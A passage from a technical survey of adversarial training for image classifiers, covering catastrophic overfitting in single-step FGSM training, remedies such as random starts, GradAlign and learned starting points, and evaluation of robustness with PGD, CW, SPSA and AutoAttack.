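The two networks resisted their attacks in different ways. After the FGSM collapse, a step about 20% as long as the full FGSM step did the most damage. Longer steps in the same direction did less harm because the network had learned to classify inputs correctly around the point where the full step lands. FGSM always takes the full step, so it misses the adversarial examples along the way, much as it missed the high loss in the ripple example.

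This may also be why Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained with a single fixed budget became robust only to that budget. They avoided this by choosing a random budget of up to 16 for each training image.

DeepFool does not take a fixed step, and the network trained on it formed no such region. Larger changes to an image still did more harm than smaller ones, but DeepFool's steps became too short to be effective. The reason is probably the sharp increase in gradient size that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli measured during the collapse. DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the correct label's lead by the slope. If the lead is 2 and the slope is 10, it moves the image by 0.2. If the slope near the image steepens to 40 but flattens further out, DeepFool moves the image by only 0.05 and may stop well before the boundary.

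The DeepFool result makes it unlikely that overfitting comes only from FGSM's recognisable patterns. Training appears to produce whatever fault in the model makes the attack's search fail, so attacks that search differently lead to different faults.

Small networks can also overfit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained on CIFAR-10 at 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small random changes to the image. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71.

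This partly answers a doubt about the 2017 test by Carlini and colleagues, whose networks had only 72 hidden neurons and might have been too simple to overfit. Even a very small network can overfit to FGSM, but overfitting to PGD, which takes many steps from a random start, might require a more flexible network.

### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM at a random point within the budget, as in PGD, could prevent the collapse. The attack still took only one step before clipping the result. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD from 10 random starts.

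| Training attack | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
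| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

They also checked the method with an exact verifier. On MNIST, they trained two small convolutional networks with a budget of 0.3, one on random-start FGSM and the other on 40-step PGD, and verified both at 0.1. The FGSM-trained network had 97.53% accuracy under PGD and 96.8% exact accuracy, a gap of about 0.7 percentage points. The gap for the PGD-trained network was about 1.0 points, so single-step training had not made PGD's estimate less reliable. They could not verify the networks at 0.3, where overfitting would be more likely.

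Wong and colleagues conclude from these results that defenders do not need a strong attack during training. This holds only while the network stays robust to changes the training attack does not find, which a random start does not guarantee. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start raised the largest usable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero again at 10/255.

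Longer training also brings the collapse back. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) planned 100 epochs of random-start FGSM training for each of 25 random seeds. Every run collapsed before epoch 70. Wong and colleagues had trained for only 30 epochs, with a different learning-rate schedule.

In more recent methods, the random seed can still determine whether training collapses, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a method avoids overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trains with a one-step attack based on an Lp norm in place of FGSM's sign step, and reaches 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. When the same recipe used a plain FGSM step, one of three seeds collapsed, but the other two reached 49.34%.

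Researchers disagree about why random starts help. Wong and colleagues think the training examples need to cover the whole permitted region. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. As evidence, they found that the pixel changes PGD used to fool a collapsed network were often between zero and ε.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD examples after pushing every pixel change out to exactly plus or minus ε. If variety were essential, this should have reduced robustness, but accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Robustness depended on how well the attack searched for a corner of the permitted region, and PGD had used ten steps to choose one.

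They argue instead that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over short distances. With the settings Wong and colleagues recommend, a random start gives changes about as large in L2 as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM with that shorter step reached 45.35%, against 45.60% with the random start.

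But smaller changes cannot be the whole explanation either. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start and removed the final clipping, which makes the changes larger and can take them outside the budget. This raised accuracy under PGD from 43.57% to 47.56% and extended the usable budget from 8/255 to 11/255. Shortening the step also has a drawback, because the network then trains only on changes smaller than those it will face.

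### Keeping the gradients useful

The simplest remedy is to run PGD on a few training images after each epoch and stop training when accuracy on them drops. Wong and colleagues found that a single batch and five PGD steps were enough to detect the collapse. Stopping early preserves the robustness the network has at that point, but leaves it with less training. In the table above, the stopped network is about 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the one that collapsed. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments at a budget of 16/255, random-start FGSM with early stopping reached 22.24% accuracy under attack, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

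They designed a method called GradAlign to prevent the collapse instead. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

Here η is a random change within the budget. The penalty is zero when the gradients at the image and at the random point have the same direction. It keeps the loss close to linear, so one gradient step is still a good way to search for adversarial examples. FGSM training with this penalty did not collapse on CIFAR-10, even at a budget of 32/255 or over 200 epochs at a smaller budget. Its robustness came close to that of ten-step PGD training. Training with the penalty takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

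In their experiments, GradAlign prevented overfitting to FGSM by keeping the attack effective, but it did not prevent overfitting to the training images. Training with it for more than 30 epochs still made the network slightly less robust on test images.

Pan's remedy resets the network's weights to their running average, described earlier, which stays robust for longer. It does this whenever the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD drops too far on a set of validation images. Pan combined the reset with a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's scores for the original and the attacked image. Half of the runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs with it did, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. The reset fails with plain FGSM training because the average drifts too.

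One of Pan's unsuccessful variants measured the difference in scores from the attack's random starting point instead of from the original image. The network could then reduce the penalty by flattening its scores in exactly the direction the attack used, and it lost its robustness. A remedy for overfitting can itself cause gradient masking if its penalty depends too closely on the attack.

### Whether a rescued network has overfitted to PGD

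Li and colleagues found that random-start FGSM does not always avoid the collapse. When they tested a successful run every ten batches, they saw its robustness drop suddenly and then recover almost at once. Tests at the end of each epoch had missed this. Li and colleagues think random starts occasionally let the attack produce harmful changes again, and training on those changes restores the network.

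To test this idea, they removed the random start and used PGD to help the network recover when it collapsed. Every 20 batches they measured accuracy under PGD on a validation batch, and if it had dropped by more than ten percentage points, they trained on ten-step PGD examples for the next 20 batches. The network collapsed several times but always recovered. The ease of recovery fits Pan's finding that the robust and collapsed weights have similar training loss, with no barrier between them.

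Li and colleagues used PGD both to rescue the network and to measure its recovery, so the network might have overfitted to PGD instead. They ran four attacks on a network immediately after a rescue, but they do not say that they lengthened or adapted the attacks for it.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.22% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 10 random starts | 39.41% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.05% |
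| Fast adaptive boundary (FAB), which seeks the smallest successful change | 38.68% |

The strongest attack lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points more than ten-step PGD did. If the network had overfitted to PGD as badly as others had to FGSM, the difference would have been tens of points. This is good evidence that the rescue restored real robustness. But it comes from one network, and all four attacks follow gradients, so they could all miss the same weakness.

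The complete method, with random starts and PGD rescues, reached 48.43% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 46.14% for random-start FGSM alone and 51.74% for full PGD training. Training on a weaker attack can therefore leave a network less robust even when training does not end in collapse.

Attack strength seems to matter most late in training. Li and colleagues used their FGSM method for the first 70 epochs, then switched to PGD for fewer than ten. This reached 53.09%, slightly better than PGD throughout, in about a quarter of the time. They reason that an undertrained network is vulnerable to almost any attack, so a strong one adds little at first. The attack needs to become stronger as the network learns to resist the weaker one. Starting with a smaller budget, 4/255 instead of 8/255, also helped. The success of this curriculum suggests that early training on a weak attack does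 not leave lasting damage.

### Whether multi-step training can collapse

Networks can collapse even when the training attack takes more than one step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained networks on two-step PGD, with each step half the size of the budget, and these collapsed too, though only at larger budgets than with FGSM. Networks also collapsed under "free" adversarial training, which attacks the same batch several times and updates the weights after every step. Adding GradAlign prevented the collapse in two-step training at 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no collapse for ten-step PGD at any budget up to 16/255.

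Step length may explain part of this pattern. At a budget of 16/255, their two-step attack moves each pixel by 8/255 per step, which is longer than the FGSM step at which training began to fail. Their ten-step attack moves it by 3.2/255 per step. If step length alone determined whether training fails, ten-step training would not be at risk until the budget reached about 35/255. This is a rough extrapolation, and the real threshold could be higher because a ten-step attack has more chances to correct a bad step.

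Recent work has not settled whether training on longer attacks can also collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* finds that multi-step PGD training does not make a network rely on trigger-like patterns as FGSM training does. It attributes the difference to PGD exploring a wider variety of directions. *SORA* (2026), which proposes another fast training method, describes the collapse as more prevalent in single-step training but does not say that it occurs only there. Neither paper reports a collapse in training on PGD with seven or more steps.

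The absence of a collapse is reassuring, but a network could overfit to PGD without one. The collapse in FGSM training is easy to see because PGD is much better than FGSM at finding adversarial examples, and because the gap between accuracy against the two attacks opens within an epoch. A gap that widened slowly over many epochs would produce no sudden drop.

Running PGD for longer is an obvious check. The larger network that Mądry and colleagues trained on seven-step PGD had 50.0% accuracy under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. The shorter attack overstated its robustness by at least 4.2 points, compared with 95.1 points for FGSM on the FGSM-trained network. But if a network has learned to make this kind of search fail, extra steps or random starts may not expose the weakness, so the test needs an attack that searches differently.

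## Training experiments: using Carlini-Wagner examples, losses and other starting points

The CW attack searches differently from PGD, so defenders might train on it as well as test with it. They could run it once and retrain the network on the images it produces, but the network may learn only those images. They could have PGD maximise the CW loss on class scores instead of cross-entropy, but the network may learn to mislead searches that follow that loss. Or they could start PGD from an example found by another attack, but the network may learn to block the search from those starting points.

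### Retraining on stored images

Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested the stored-image design on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.37% accuracy on unaltered images. They used the L2 version of CW with the least likely class as the target, and it fooled the classifier every time. They then added 50,000 CW images to the 50,000 original training images and retrained. The retrained network correctly classified 90.8% of the stored CW test images, nearly the same share as for unaltered images. But when they ran CW again on the retrained network, it succeeded 99% of the time. Results with DeepFool were similar, with 90.13% accuracy on stored images and a 99% success rate when the attack was run again.

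Thakur and colleagues explain that the fresh attack has access to the retrained network's gradients. A network can also easily learn to classify CW images correctly without becoming robust, because the images lie just across the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is 0.100 from an image and the stored CW example is at 0.101. If retraining moves the boundary to 0.110, the network classifies the stored example correctly, but a fresh attack succeeds at 0.111.

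The network has overfitted to the images the attack produced earlier. It still fails against the same attack, so this is not attack overfitting as Carlini and colleagues define it. The Mądry recipe avoids this problem by generating new adversarial images against the current weights in every batch.

Retraining may still have helped despite the 99% success rate, because CW has no limit on the size of its changes and can succeed on a robust network by making a larger one. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran CW on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, but the mean L2 distance was 0.69, compared with 0.13 on an undefended network.

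### Training on the nearest example an attack can find

A defender could avoid stale images by running CW again for every batch, but Rony and colleagues consider the attack too slow for training. Much of the time goes into searching for the constant c, which balances the distance against the penalty. On MNIST, the best value of c ranged from about 0.0005 to 32, depending on the image.

They designed a faster attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which needs no such constant. It keeps the altered image on a sphere around the original and adjusts the radius at each step.

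1. Take a step that raises the cross-entropy loss.
2. Shrink the radius by 5% if the image before the step already fooled the network, or enlarge it by 5% if not.
3. Move the altered image onto the resized sphere.
4. Repeat, then return the closest image that fooled the network.

With 100 gradient evaluations per image, DDN reached a mean distance of 1.46 on MNIST. CW reached 1.40 but used about 54,000 evaluations per image. On CIFAR-10, DDN's mean distance was slightly lower than CW's, at 0.150 against 0.154.

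Rony and colleagues then trained networks on fresh DDN examples and compared them with Mądry and colleagues' networks. The table gives accuracy when the attacker may change an image by up to an L2 distance of 1.5 on MNIST or 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The last column uses the closest example that any of the three attacks found for each image.

| Network | CW | DDN | DeepFool | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
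| MNIST, Mądry | 73.0% | 69.9% | 93.1% | 67.3% |
| MNIST, DDN training | 88.0% | 87.6% | 92.7% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 57.1% | 56.9% | 64.7% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, DDN training | 67.9% | 68.0% | 69.9% | 67.6% |

On CIFAR-10, CW lowered the accuracy of the DDN-trained networks by only 0.1 points more than DDN did, and on MNIST it did slightly worse than DDN. If the networks had overfitted to DDN, CW should have done clearly better. These results are reassuring, although both attacks use gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples.

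The lead over Mądry and colleagues' networks is weaker evidence about the choice of attack, because those networks were trained with an L-infinity budget, while this test measures L2, the norm used in DDN training. The network designs also differed.

Training on the nearest adversarial example has a weakness when the attack finds none. *MMA Training* (2018), which trains a network to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary, points out that DDN training then uses the unaltered image. MMA training instead treats the image as very far from the boundary and leaves it out of the update. In both methods, a network that makes the attack fail on an image is no longer trained to be robust there. PGD training still uses the worst point the search reached, even if that point doesn't fool the network. DDN and MMA training reached similar robustness in L2, so the difference in how they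 handle failed attacks seems to have mattered little.

### The CW loss inside PGD training

Replacing the loss takes much less computation than running the full CW attack. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 using ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They changed the loss that PGD maximises but kept cross-entropy for updating the weights. One alternative was the CW loss, which they call the margin loss. Another was the KL divergence, which measures how far the network's predicted probabilities move from those on the unaltered image.

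They tested each network with 40-step PGD on the margin loss, then with a stronger combination of attacks that used several losses, more steps and more restarts.

| Loss that PGD maximised in training | Unaltered images | PGD on margin loss | Stronger combination | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 |
| KL divergence | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% | 2.14 |
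| Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 |

The margin-trained network was the best of the three against the attack it had trained on, but two points worse than the cross-entropy network against the stronger combination. Ten runs of the cross-entropy baseline varied by only about 0.23 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Gowal and colleagues describe the result as gradient masking. It also fits Carlini and colleagues' definition of attack overfitting, though it is far milder than the collapse under FGSM training.

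The stronger combination also includes attacks that use the margin loss, with 200 steps and 10 restarts. The extra searching could account for some of the drop, so the result does not prove that the network learned to resist the margin loss in particular. With 500,000 additional training images, the margin-trained network's drop was slightly larger, at 6.35 points.

The drop shrank to 3.19 points when they used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that fits the unaltered images and penalises changes in the network's predictions under attack. A network's tendency to overfit therefore depends on both the attacker's loss and the loss used to update the network's weights. Another defence, MART, changes the latter to treat misclassified images differently. In an extreme case, a large network trained with MART had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 60.63% under the stronger combination.

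These results complicate Robey and colleagues' case for giving the attacker a margin loss. Their argument that cross-entropy can lead an exact search to the wrong example still holds, but a loss that is better for an exact search may be easier for a network to learn to defeat when the search is approximate. The margin loss compares the correct class's score only with the highest wrong one. A network might therefore steer the attack toward one wrong class where it makes little progress, leaving a nearer boundary with another class unexplored. Robey and colleagues attack every wrong class separately, which should make this harder, but Gowal and colleagues did not test that version in training.

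### Learned and stored starting points

Jia and others tried replacing the random start with one designed to help the attack. They wanted to make FGSM training as robust as PGD training without its many steps.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, used a second network, a generator with only three layers, to choose the attack's starting point. The generator takes the image and the signs of the loss gradient at that image, and outputs a perturbation within the budget. FGSM takes one step from there, and the classifier trains on the result. The generator trains to raise the classifier's loss and updates once for every 20 classifier updates, so the starting points adapt as the classifier changes.

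In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reused old perturbations instead. They tried starting the attack from the previous batch's perturbations, which were made for other images, and from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch. The best version computes the starting perturbation from a running total of the image's gradient signs over all earlier epochs. They also added a training loss penalty on the squared difference between the network's outputs before and after the FGSM step.

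*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already carried perturbations over from one epoch to the next. It took only one attack step per epoch, but the accumulated perturbations looked similar to those from 10-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and 40-step PGD on MNIST.

The next table compares the two methods with simpler ones on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. Every attack, including CW, has a budget of 8/255. The results for each network come from the checkpoint that performed best against ten-step PGD.

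| Training attack | Unaltered images | PGD, 50 steps | CW | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 73.81% | 41.26% | 39.84% | 37.07% | 51 min |
| PGD, 2 steps | 86.28% | 47.01% | 47.73% | 44.47% | 77 min |
| PGD, 4 steps | 86.15% | 47.56% | 48.11% | 45.11% | 119 min |
| FGSM, learned start | 84.86% | 52.18% | 51.00% | 48.50% | 83 min |
| FGSM, stored start and penalty | 81.72% | 54.17% | 50.75% | 49.00% | 73 min |
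| PGD, 10 steps | 82.32% | 52.60% | 51.08% | 48.68% | 265 min |

Only the network trained with random-start FGSM had collapsed by the end of its 110 epochs. Both new methods took less than a third as long as ten-step PGD training and produced networks about as robust to AutoAttack.

Much of the stored-start method's improvement came from the penalty. Random-start FGSM with the penalty reached 46.80% under AutoAttack and did not collapse, while stored starts without the penalty reached 43.99%. When both used the penalty, stored starts scored 2.2 points higher than random ones. The penalty also accounts for the extra 22 minutes of training.

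A test with PGD alone would have exaggerated the benefit of stored starts. The network trained with them scored 1.57 points higher than the PGD-trained one under 50-step PGD, but only 0.32 higher under AutoAttack and 0.33 lower under CW. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where it scored 2.27 points higher under PGD, 0.19 higher under AutoAttack and 0.79 lower under CW. This could be mild overfitting to searches that resemble PGD.

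The starting point is unlikely to be the only cause. On CIFAR-10, PGD and AutoAttack accuracy differed by 5.17 points for stored starts with the penalty, but by 2.72 without it. Like the penalty in Pan's unsuccessful variant, this one measures how much the scores change from the attack's starting point. A milder form of the masking in Pan's network could explain the wider difference, although Jia and colleagues' network did not collapse as Pan's did.

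A classifier can also learn to resist its generator's attacks. When the generator received the image but not the gradient, training collapsed, and the final network had 21.34% accuracy under ten-step PGD, 7.59% under 50-step PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. The network stayed robust when the generator also received the gradient.

Starting the attack from a stored perturbation may also keep the search in an area that the network has already learned to defend. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises this concern about a different kind of training that also carries adversarial perturbations over from one batch to the next. It warns that the model being trained might trap the attack at a local extremum, so it evaluates with new perturbations and more steps.

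Storing starting points also takes memory, because the best version keeps a perturbation and a gradient total for every training image. On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues could use only the previous-batch version. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes a later method that saves memory by keeping a few universal perturbations, each of which can be used for many images.

### Starting PGD from a CW example

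Unlike the exact search of 2017, none of these training methods starts from a CW example. Two searches of the preprint literature found no training method that does.

In principle, starting PGD from CW examples would be a simple change to the Mądry recipe. For each image, the training program would run the L-infinity version of CW against the current weights, project the result back into the budget if it lay outside, and take the usual seven PGD steps from there. When CW succeeded within the budget, PGD would start at a point that already fooled the network. This might help with images for which few random starts lead to an adversarial example.

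Starting PGD from CW's result would not always be better than starting from a random point. On the image of a 9 in the 2017 test, CW stopped in a poor local minimum, and PGD starting there might stay nearby. CW would also tend to return to similar points in every epoch, whereas random starts keep changing. The network could learn to defend the area around those points, and tests using CW, or PGD started from CW, would then overstate its robustness.

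The main obstacle is the amount of computation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) notes that training on K-step PGD takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as normal training. Seven-step PGD therefore needs about eight gradient evaluations per image, seven for the attack and one for the weights. Adding the average number of gradient evaluations that Rony and colleagues measured for each attack on CIFAR-10 gives an estimate for other starting points.

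| Start for seven-step PGD | Gradient evaluations per image | Cost relative to a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 8 | 1 |
| CW, up to 100 steps with one value of c | 99 | 12 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 108 | 14 |
| CW, 9 values of c with up to 10,000 steps each | 36,017 | 4,500 |

Rony and colleagues needed about 30 minutes to run the full CW attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with one graphics card. At that speed, one pass through the 50,000 training images would take about 25 hours, and 110 epochs would take almost four months. The short version of CW is far more practical, but its CIFAR-10 examples were on average 12% further from the original images than those of the full attack.

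These estimates are rough because the counts come from L2 attacks on undefended networks, while training in L-infinity would need the version of CW that repeatedly lowers a threshold. Adversarially trained networks also often need a larger c. Carlini and Wagner give a much lower estimate, that their attack is about ten times slower than iterated FGSM, probably because they compared it with an FGSM search over many budgets, which takes far more computation than seven steps at a single budget.

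A defender could save computation by running CW only once every ten epochs and storing the results as starting points. With the full attack, this would still take about 450 times as much computation as ordinary seven-step training, and the starting points would become outdated between updates.

### An experiment to isolate the starting point

A fair test would have to separate the effect of a CW start from that of the extra computation. One group of networks would train on seven-step PGD started from examples made by the 100-step CW attack. The main comparison group would run seven-step PGD from 14 random points and train on the result with the highest loss. Both groups would use 98 gradient evaluations per image to make the training examples (91 + 7 for the first and 14 × 7 for the second). A third group would train on ordinary seven-step PGD from one random start, to show how much the extra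 computation achieves on its own.

A fourth group would start at a random point whose L-infinity distance from the image equals that of the CW start. Matching the distance matters because Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start helps FGSM training partly by changing the average size of the perturbation. If the CW group did no better than this one, the distance of the start would matter more than its direction. These networks would take less computation to train, so the comparison with 14 random starts would still be needed.

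All groups should share the same network design, budget, training loss, PGD step size, number of epochs and validation attack for choosing checkpoints. CW would supply only the starting point, and PGD would maximise cross-entropy in every group, because Gowal and colleagues' results show that changing the loss alone can cause masking.

The effect may be small, so the experiment needs several random seeds. Wang and Zhang's *Bilateral Adversarial Training* compared two-step and seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, with random starts in both. Under 100-step PGD, the two networks had 46.2% and 47.2% accuracy. The two-step attack moved each pixel by up to the full budget at every step. In the earlier table, where the two-step attack used steps half that long, two-step training was about four points worse than ten-step training under AutoAttack. If results vary between seeds by about 0.23 points,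 as in Gowal and colleagues' baseline, five seeds per group would give a standard error of about 0.15 points for the difference between two groups, which is small enough to detect an effect of half a point.

The final tests should include held-out attacks, meaning attacks that no group used in training. CW does not qualify here, and attacks that optimise a similar difference between class scores are only partly independent of it. The tests should therefore also include attacks that use no gradients.

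Small MNIST networks trained in the same four groups could be verified exactly at budgets of 0.1 and 0.3. If the CW start helps PGD find examples that random starts miss, the CW-start group should have higher exact accuracy than the group with 14 random starts. If only its accuracy under PGD and CW is higher, its networks have overfitted to the new search.

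## Tests with attacks not used in training

Exact verifiers cannot yet handle the networks that classify photographs best, so most of the evidence about those networks' robustness comes from running other attacks with the same norm and perturbation budget. If a new attack fools the network on an image, the network is not robust on that image, but a failed attack does not prove robustness because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

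When researchers run several attacks, they need to combine the results image by image. Suppose one attack fools a network on half of the test images and a second attack fools it on the other half. Accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but 0% if an image counts as correct only when the network classifies it correctly under both attacks.

### The same search with a different loss

Madry and colleagues tested their own networks with FGSM, PGD and "CW", their name for PGD on the CW loss. They also used transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. In these tests, the second network was an independently trained copy of the first.

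| Attack | MNIST accuracy, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD | 93.2% (40 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD on the CW loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| PGD, transferred from the copy | 96.0% (40 steps) | 64.2% (7 steps) |
| PGD on the CW loss, transferred from the copy | 97.0% (40 steps) | 78.7% (30 steps) |

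The networks were trained only on adversarial examples generated with the cross-entropy loss. If training had made the gradients of that loss misleading, an attack using the CW loss should have found more adversarial examples than one using cross-entropy. It found slightly fewer on both datasets, even with ten extra steps on CIFAR-10.

This is a limited test, because both attacks are PGD and differ mainly in the loss. Misleading gradients could therefore make both fail. The table also gives accuracy under each attack separately, so we cannot tell how many images the model misclassified under the CW loss but classified correctly under cross-entropy.

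Transfer attacks can beat direct ones when the target masks its gradients, as they did on the FGSM-trained network described earlier. They were much weaker than direct attacks on these PGD-trained networks. Seven-step PGD reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50.0% when computed on the network itself, but only to 64.2% when computed on the copy.

### Public attacks on the same two networks

In *MNIST challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited anyone to attack a network trained with their method, and set up a matching contest in *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017). At first they kept the weights secret and accepted only transfer attacks. In late 2017 they released the weights and began to rank direct attacks. Each entrant submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images.

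| Attack on the MNIST network | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD on the CW loss, 100 steps | November 2017 | 93.04% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random starts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| PGD on the CW loss, 100 steps, 50 random starts | November 2017 | 89.71% |
| Gradient attack on the score difference, best target label | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% |
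| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Adding random starts to PGD exposed 290 more vulnerable images. The best attack submitted over the next four and a half years exposed another 162. Running PGD from different starting points therefore found most of the vulnerable images that a single run had missed, as expected from Mądry and colleagues' first-order conjecture.

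A single run of an attack can be weak on MNIST. In the secret-weights stage, AdvGAN, an attack that trains a network to generate adversarial examples, cut accuracy to 92.76% without access to the weights. This was slightly stronger than one direct run of PGD on the CW loss. With 50 random starts, the direct attacks were clearly stronger than AdvGAN.

The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 47.04% under 20-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss and 47.76% under PGD on the CW loss. Ten random starts lowered the cross-entropy figure to 45.21%, and the best entry by August 2018 lowered accuracy to 44.71%. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, then reached 44.03% with MultiTargeted, which runs PGD separately towards different wrong classes. The best transfer attack lowered accuracy only to 63.39%.

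### Searching without gradients

A network could in principle mislead every gradient-based attack in the contests. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) looked for this in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, using the SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) attack. They call the attack gap a model's "obscurity" to an attack.

SPSA estimates a slope by making small changes to the image and measuring what happens to the class scores.

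1. Draw a random pattern v that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel.
2. Measure the correct class's lead over the best wrong class at x + s·v and at x − s·v, where s is a small number.
3. Divide the difference by 2s and multiply it by v, which gives a rough slope for every pixel.
4. Average over many patterns, take a step that reduces the lead, and project the result back into the budget.

Because s is not infinitely small, a ripple in the loss may not affect the measured slope. In the one-pixel example from the theory section, the ripple gives the wrong label's lead a slope of −10 at the original image. The lead is −2.2 at −0.02 and −1.8 at +0.02, so with s = 0.02 the measured slope is 0.4 / 0.04 = 10, the same as without the ripple.

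Uesato and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with Mądry's method. Its accuracy was 47% under a gradient attack and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded after PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. They call this "far from conclusive". SPSA is orders of magnitude less efficient than a gradient attack, so its failure on a given image is weak evidence that the network is robust there.

But SPSA did well against defences with unusable gradients. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to clean each image before classifying it. Its accuracy was 75% under transferred FGSM examples and 10% under SPSA. If PGD training had damaged the gradients this badly, SPSA should have found many adversarial images that PGD missed.

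### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers were testing their defences with so many attacks and settings that their results were hard to compare. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

1. APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size.
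2. APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, once towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses into each of nine wrong classes. It shares this aim with the CW attack, but estimates where the boundary lies by treating it as flat.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs the network's scores but not its gradients.

APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget, which is enough to cross the whole permitted region in one step. In a 100-step run, it checks the loss at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and Croce and Hein found that its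 loss tends to level off early, so extra steps achieve little.

The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) corrects a problem of scale. In its simpler, untargeted form it is

DLR = −( Z_y − highest other score ) / ( highest score − third-highest score )

where Z_y is the score of the correct class. If that score is 9 and the next two are 6 and 4, the DLR loss is −3/5 = −0.6. Multiplying every score by 100, roughly the effect of defensive distillation, doesn't change any of the network's decisions. It leaves the DLR loss at −0.6 but changes the CW loss from −3 to −300 and makes the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. One CIFAR-10 defence appeared to have 79.67% accuracy under APGD-CE. Under the full AutoAttack it had 40.22%.

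Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the two challenge networks. The first column of results below gives the accuracy they took as previously reported.

| Network | Reported | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 3.00 points from the original figure. APGD-CE, which uses the same cross-entropy loss that the network was trained against, accounted for 2.29 of those points. The other three attacks, which use different losses and search methods, added only 0.71. Most of the error in the original figure came from too short a search, and there is little sign that the network had learned to resist cross-entropy attacks in particular.

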